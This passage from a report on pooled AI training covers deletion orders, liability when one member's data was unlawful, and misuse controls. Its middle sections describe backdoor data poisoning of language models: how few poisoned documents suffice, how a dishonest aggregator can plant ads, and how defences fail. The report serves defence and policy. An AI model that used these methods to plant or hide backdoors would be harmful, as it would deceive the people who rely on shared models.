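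Approximate unlearning may be enough when a firm wants to honour a request that the law does not strictly require, but it is weak evidence that a pool has complied with an order to erase data.

### Orders to delete whole models

Authorities sometimes order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021, the FTC proposed such an order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Everalbum had to delete the improperly obtained photos and the models developed with them, though it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, who welcomed the order as a correction to earlier cases in which the agency had let companies keep technology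 built on wrongly obtained data.

Everalbum had collected the photos itself. In a pool, one firm may break the rules while others hold the model, as in a later case about the dating site OkCupid. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given another company nearly three million users' photos, against its own privacy policy and without contractual limits on their use. The settlement terms the FTC announced in March 2026 prohibit OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but do not mention deleting models.

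Clarifai, the AI company that received the photos, deleted them and the models trained on them even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The deletion came almost twelve years after the transfer, and it is not known whether other models derived from Clarifai's still exist.

The South Korean payment company Kakao Pay sent customers' data to Alipay without their proper consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that predicted whether App Store customers would have enough money to pay. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2025), fined Kakao Pay about $4.2 million and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. The IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes the order as putting South Korea at the leading edge of privacy enforcement.

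In June 2026, a Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the court found that customers had agreed to the use of their data for identification and billing, but not for these scores. The ruling did not cover the order against Alipay.

This case matters to members of data pools because Alipay lost its model over data that Kakao Pay had no right to share. Alipay was partly responsible, however, since Kakao Pay had prepared the data in the way Alipay requested, and the whole model depended on that data. A pool in which only one of five members had shared data unlawfully would have a better argument for retraining its model instead of destroying it. EU authorities have a similar choice. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models says they may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data or, in some cases, of the whole model.

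### When one of five firms had no right to its data

Suppose five lenders train a model to predict late payments, and each contributes 200,000 customer records. A year later, one lender discovers that it bought 30,000 of its records from a broker who had no right to sell them.

The lenders first need to find out which records are affected. If the fifth lender kept a manifest that lists the source of each file, the lenders can remove the broker's 30,000 records and retrain on the other 970,000. If it merged the broker's records with its own and discarded the labels, they may have to remove all 200,000 records it contributed.

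The five lenders also have to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime. Four of them did nothing wrong, but if all five are joint controllers under EU law, customers can bring their complaints to any of them. A sensible plan would be to tell the privacy authority, stop using the model for new decisions and propose a date for replacing it. The authority is more likely to accept this plan if the lenders can show exactly which data they will remove.

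Next, the lenders have to find every copy of the shared model and every model derived from it. Each lender may have fine-tuned the shared model on its own customers' data, and one may have used the shared model's answers to train another model. All these versions depend partly on the broker's records. The lenders need a list of them, which they should have started when they first received the shared model.

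Someone then has to pay for the retraining and the lost use of the model. Suppose the four other lenders each spend €50,000 to retrain without the fifth lender's data, and each loses another €80,000 by going without the model for two months. Their total loss is €520,000. If the fifth lender's contract limits its liability to €250,000, the others still lose €67,500 each. The fifth lender may be able to claim money back from the broker, if the broker is still in business.

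Retraining doesn't correct decisions the lenders have already made. If the old model led one of them to refuse a customer credit, the refusal stands until someone reviews her application. The lenders can tell which applications to review only if they recorded which version of the model they used for each decision.

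## Whether pooling strengthens or weakens controls on misuse

A jointly trained model could cause serious harm if someone sabotages it during training, steals it, or uses it to design something dangerous. No data pool is publicly known to have led to any of these. The evidence comes from experiments, models built by single companies, and reasoning about what could go wrong.

Controls on misuse can apply to the data that enters training, to who holds the finished model, and to how people use it.

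### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding records to the training data to make the model misbehave. The most worrying kind creates a backdoor. The model works normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor. In a pool, one member's poisoned records could put a backdoor into a model that every member uses.

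A large pool may do little to dilute a small amount of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase. The largest models were no safer than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of it.

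The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what many pools do. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples an attack needed. However, the backdoors were simple, and further training on clean data weakened some of them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the safety training that developers normally add later.

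Averaging several members' updates gives federated pools some protection that these tests do not measure. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated ten honest members, some or all of which had unknowingly taken in poisoned data from outside. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the backdoor trigger worked less than 1 percent of the time when one member had such data, and more than 60 percent of the time when four did. When all ten did, the trigger worked more than 70 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of only 2 percent.

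The greater danger may therefore be a source that several members share. If four of five firms buy the same data set, an attacker has to poison it only once. Two existing defences that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped the attack when fewer than half the members had poisoned data, but failed when most did, because poisoned updates then looked normal. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a defence for honest members with poisoned records, and a pool can combine it with existing defences against dishonest members. More simply, the operator can ask members which outside suppliers they use and look for overlaps.

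The operator is a risk too. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a dishonest operator can make a shared language model insert advertisements into its answers without seeing the members' records. The effect gradually faded when members fine-tuned the finished model on their own clean data, which many members would do anyway to improve accuracy.

Training on pooled data carries less risk of poisoning than training on text from the open web, where anyone can post, because the pool's members are known and can be held to contracts. But it carries more risk than training only on records a firm produced itself.

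### When a defence rejects an honest member

Many defences compare the members' updates and ignore any that stand out. Suppose five members propose changing one weight by 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 8. The last member pulls the average up to 3.24, but the median, or middle value, is 2.1 and would stay there even if that member sent 8,000.

Discarding an update because it differs from the others works well if the member who sent it is a saboteur. But that member may be an honest company that has studied an unusual family of proteins, and the pool then loses the knowledge it most needed. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that the more honest members' data differs, the harder it becomes to tell malicious updates from honest ones. These defences are therefore weakest when members hold very different data, which is also when pooling is most useful.

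The problem shows up in real medical data. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight ways of combining updates on data from groups of four or six hospitals or regions. ("Byzantine" members are those that may send arbitrary or malicious updates.) In a heart-disease data set, a Swiss hospital with only 30 training patients sent the most unusual updates. The defences that worked with so few members gave that hospital between half and two-thirds of an equal share of influence.

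In a set of skin images, the largest centre was the unusual member. It held 53.4 percent of the training data. Taking the median of members' contributions cut this centre's influence to about half of an equal share. Even with no attacker, the model's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 44.3 percent.

Giving larger members more weight created the opposite problem. If the median weights each centre by its number of images, a centre with more than half of the images always supplies the middle value. One centre had that many, so the other five had almost no influence on the model. When this centre sent malicious updates, accuracy fell to about 12 percent, close to random guessing.

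Many pools are also too small for some defences. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five members to withstand one bad member, and a stricter method called Bulyan needs seven. The OpenFold3 project, with five companies, could have used Krum, but AISB Bind had only four.

In Malkani's tests, the best compromise was to limit how far any one update could move the model rather than reject the update. With no attacker, this method's accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary averaging on two data sets and was 2.5 points higher on the third. The tests used simple models and measured general damage to accuracy, but a backdoor might need only a change small enough to stay within the limit.

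*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite warning sign, too much agreement between members. Members planting the same backdoor send similar updates, while honest members' updates vary. In simulations with ten members, up to four of them malicious, the method wrongly flagged only 2.33 percent of honest members. It mostly kept the attack's success rate below 10 percent, although the rate reached 21 percent in one test of harmful requests. The method may help less in a pool of five, because a saboteur there may be acting alone, with no accomplice sending similar updates.

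FedGraph also requires access to every member's update, which secure aggregation prevents. *Giskard* (2026) partly solves this by calculating a median without revealing the separate updates. In tests with 100 members, 25 of them malicious, the median worked well when members' data differed moderately, but not when it differed severely. Five companies with very different research programmes could be a harder case.

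### One gatekeeper or many copies

Partners of Lilly's TuneLab use its models through hosted software. A host can refuse a suspicious user, log queries and cut off access. The consortium's OpenFold3 model went to all five companies that trained it, and if all nine members joined a project, the weights would be in nine places.

The risk of theft rises with the number of companies that hold a copy of the model's weights. If each company has a 2 percent chance per year of losing them, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five companies and 17 percent with nine. Security also varies between companies. If four companies each have a 1 percent chance and a fifth has a 10 percent chance, the combined chance is about 14 percent, mostly because of the fifth. Penalising a careless member under a contract would not recover the stolen weights.

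These companies differ from ordinary users, however, because they know one another, sign contracts and already guard secret structures that rivals want. A single gatekeeper also has weaknesses, since one break-in may be enough to defeat its controls and outsiders may be unable to check how it uses the model. Several well-guarded copies seem acceptable for a model that predicts how drugs fit into proteins. If a model could substantially help someone make a weapon, a gatekeeper is safer because it can still withdraw access after a mistake.

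Each drug company keeps control over computations on its own data, but this does not limit what another member does with the finished weights, so it does not settle whether pooling strengthens or weakens controls on misuse.

Federated learning also makes it harder to hold a model back for testing. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) recommends that developers of powerful biological models delay release while independent experts test them and strengthen defences, such as the screening of DNA orders. But members of a federated pool receive the weights throughout training, so each has a nearly finished model by the last round. To delay members' access too, the pool would have to train inside environments that members cannot open, or stop for tests partway through.

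Some pools produce several models. Apheris launched its ADMET Network in February to predict how the body absorbs and processes drugs and whether they are toxic (Apheris, 2026). Founding members include Lundbeck, Orion Pharma, Recursion and Servier. Each member fine-tunes the shared model on its own data and keeps the result private. The network has five drug companies and two more are joining, according to Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, so it would produce seven private models. A safety test of the shared model could miss dangers that fine-tuning adds.

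Project Tapestry goes furthest in the other direction. The AI Alliance plans an open base model and gives every partner the right to build its own version. It asks contributors to describe where their data came from and what uses they permit. Those descriptions help control what enters training, but once the weights are public, nobody can stop outsiders from retraining the model for other purposes.

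### Toxicity data

Pooling toxicity data has clear benefits. Apheris estimates that the problems its ADMET models are designed to predict account for 40 to 45 percent of drug failures in clinical trials. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic helps chemists avoid them, but someone could also use it to look for them.

In 2021, a company's researchers described how they had redirected a drug-design model to design toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research. Nobody made the new molecules, so they may be less toxic than the model predicted. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes that the researchers used public data. The demonstration did not involve a pool, so it shows a danger of drug-design models in general.

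A pool could increase this danger by making predictions more reliable for unfamiliar molecules, which is also the main reason drug companies want one. Someone with a list of toxic molecules would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and produce enough of it. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, treat each of these steps as a barrier that remains even with a better model.

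Campbell and colleagues point out that federated learning hides sensitive data but does not steer the model away from dangerous chemistry. Leaving out the most toxic molecules does not reliably solve this, because a model can extrapolate from milder ones. They propose adding noise only to the sensitive records, so that predictions become unreliable there but stay accurate elsewhere. In their test on real molecules, the model predicted how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

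Drug companies would accept such noise only if it did not affect ordinary drug candidates. In a federated pool, every member would also have to follow the same rule, because a member that trained on the original records would partly restore what the others had hidden. Secure aggregation would make this hard to notice.

### Graded access to pathogen data

The most detailed proposal for controlling hazardous biological data comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort data by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous things about viruses:

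| Level | Data, in general terms | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
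| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural viruses | Screening in advance |

At the top two Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), researchers would work in a trusted research environment, much like the locked environments that some pools use.

The proposal assumes that a model's abilities depend on its training data, and there is some evidence for this. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model did worse on tasks involving human viruses. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers currently have to guess what to exclude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, but not necessarily these five levels.

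The BDL rules would barely affect most drug pools. Protein structures generally fall under BDL-0, but new structures of viral proteins from an antiviral project could fall under BDL-1. The rules would cover private companies, which many earlier US research rules do not, but they would apply only to newly created data, and much of a drug company's contribution comes from past research. They would also cover only pathogens, so they would exclude the ADMET Network's data on toxic chemicals.

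A federated pool of high-level pathogen data would be much harder to fit into the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid weights trained on high-hazard data from leaving the secure environment, but ordinary federated averaging exports weights from every site in every round. They do list federated learning among the controls for BDL-4, but for training systems that detect misuse across institutions, not for training a shared virus model.

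One solution would be to treat the whole pool as a single secure environment. Each site and the central server would meet the same security standard, and members would use the finished model through a host. The data would stay at its source, but members would not get their own copies of the model, which are one of the main attractions of a consortium.

Pooling could also make it harder to classify data correctly. Under the proposal, scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision. That could work within each member of a pool, but five collections that seem harmless separately might together teach a model something dangerous, and nobody in a federated pool sees all the data. Trump and colleagues warn that even large collections of genetic data from unregulated organisms may add to a model's abilities, and that outsiders cannot easily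 evaluate models trained on private data.

Members could reduce this problem by declaring how much data they hold at each level, without revealing the records. The pool would then apply the controls for the highest level present. Independent experts should also test the combined model, since it could be dangerous even if every input looks harmless.

Controls can also delay useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the levels might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the objection if officials act within days, but researchers may need the data before anyone has formally recognised an outbreak.

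It is also unclear how much data such rules should cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it an open question whether managing access to human-pathogen data would be enough. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies graded access to the models instead. Controls on a model trained on pooled data still work if someone misclassified the data.

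### Sharing warnings about abuse

When a company runs a shared model on its own computers, only that company can watch how its staff use it. A host could keep a central log, but drug companies would not want outsiders to read their queries, because a molecule in a query can reveal a secret project. Software can avoid some of this conflict by flagging unusual patterns, such as a surge in queries at night, without reading the queries themselves.

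Rivals can also help one another detect abuse without training a model together. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The copying method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. The article relies on people familiar with the matter and concerns models that each company built separately.

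Sharing warnings takes far less data than training a model. Suppose a copier uses 1,000 fake accounts at one AI company, gets caught and moves to a second. A warning that describes how the accounts behaved could help the second company recognise similar accounts on the first day. The warning doesn't have to include the first company's training data or its other customers' conversations. Singapore's banks take a similar approach with COSMIC.

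If one company wrongly warns others that a university laboratory is copying its model, and they block the laboratory automatically, the laboratory loses access to several leading models at once. Each company should check the evidence itself and give the customer a way to appeal. Making these decisions separately may also ease antitrust concerns about cooperation between rivals.

Companies that warn each other about attempts to copy their models are protecting their commercial interests, but they could use the same channel to share warnings about people seeking help with weapons. This would work only for hosted models, because nobody reports how stolen weights are used on a private computer.

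Firms could also use a data pool to improve monitoring. Misuse is rare, so one laboratory may have too few examples to train a good detector. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that several laboratories could use federated learning to train a shared detector while keeping their access logs private. The detector would face the same poisoning risk as any other shared model, since a dishonest member could try to train it to ignore a particular kind of abuse.
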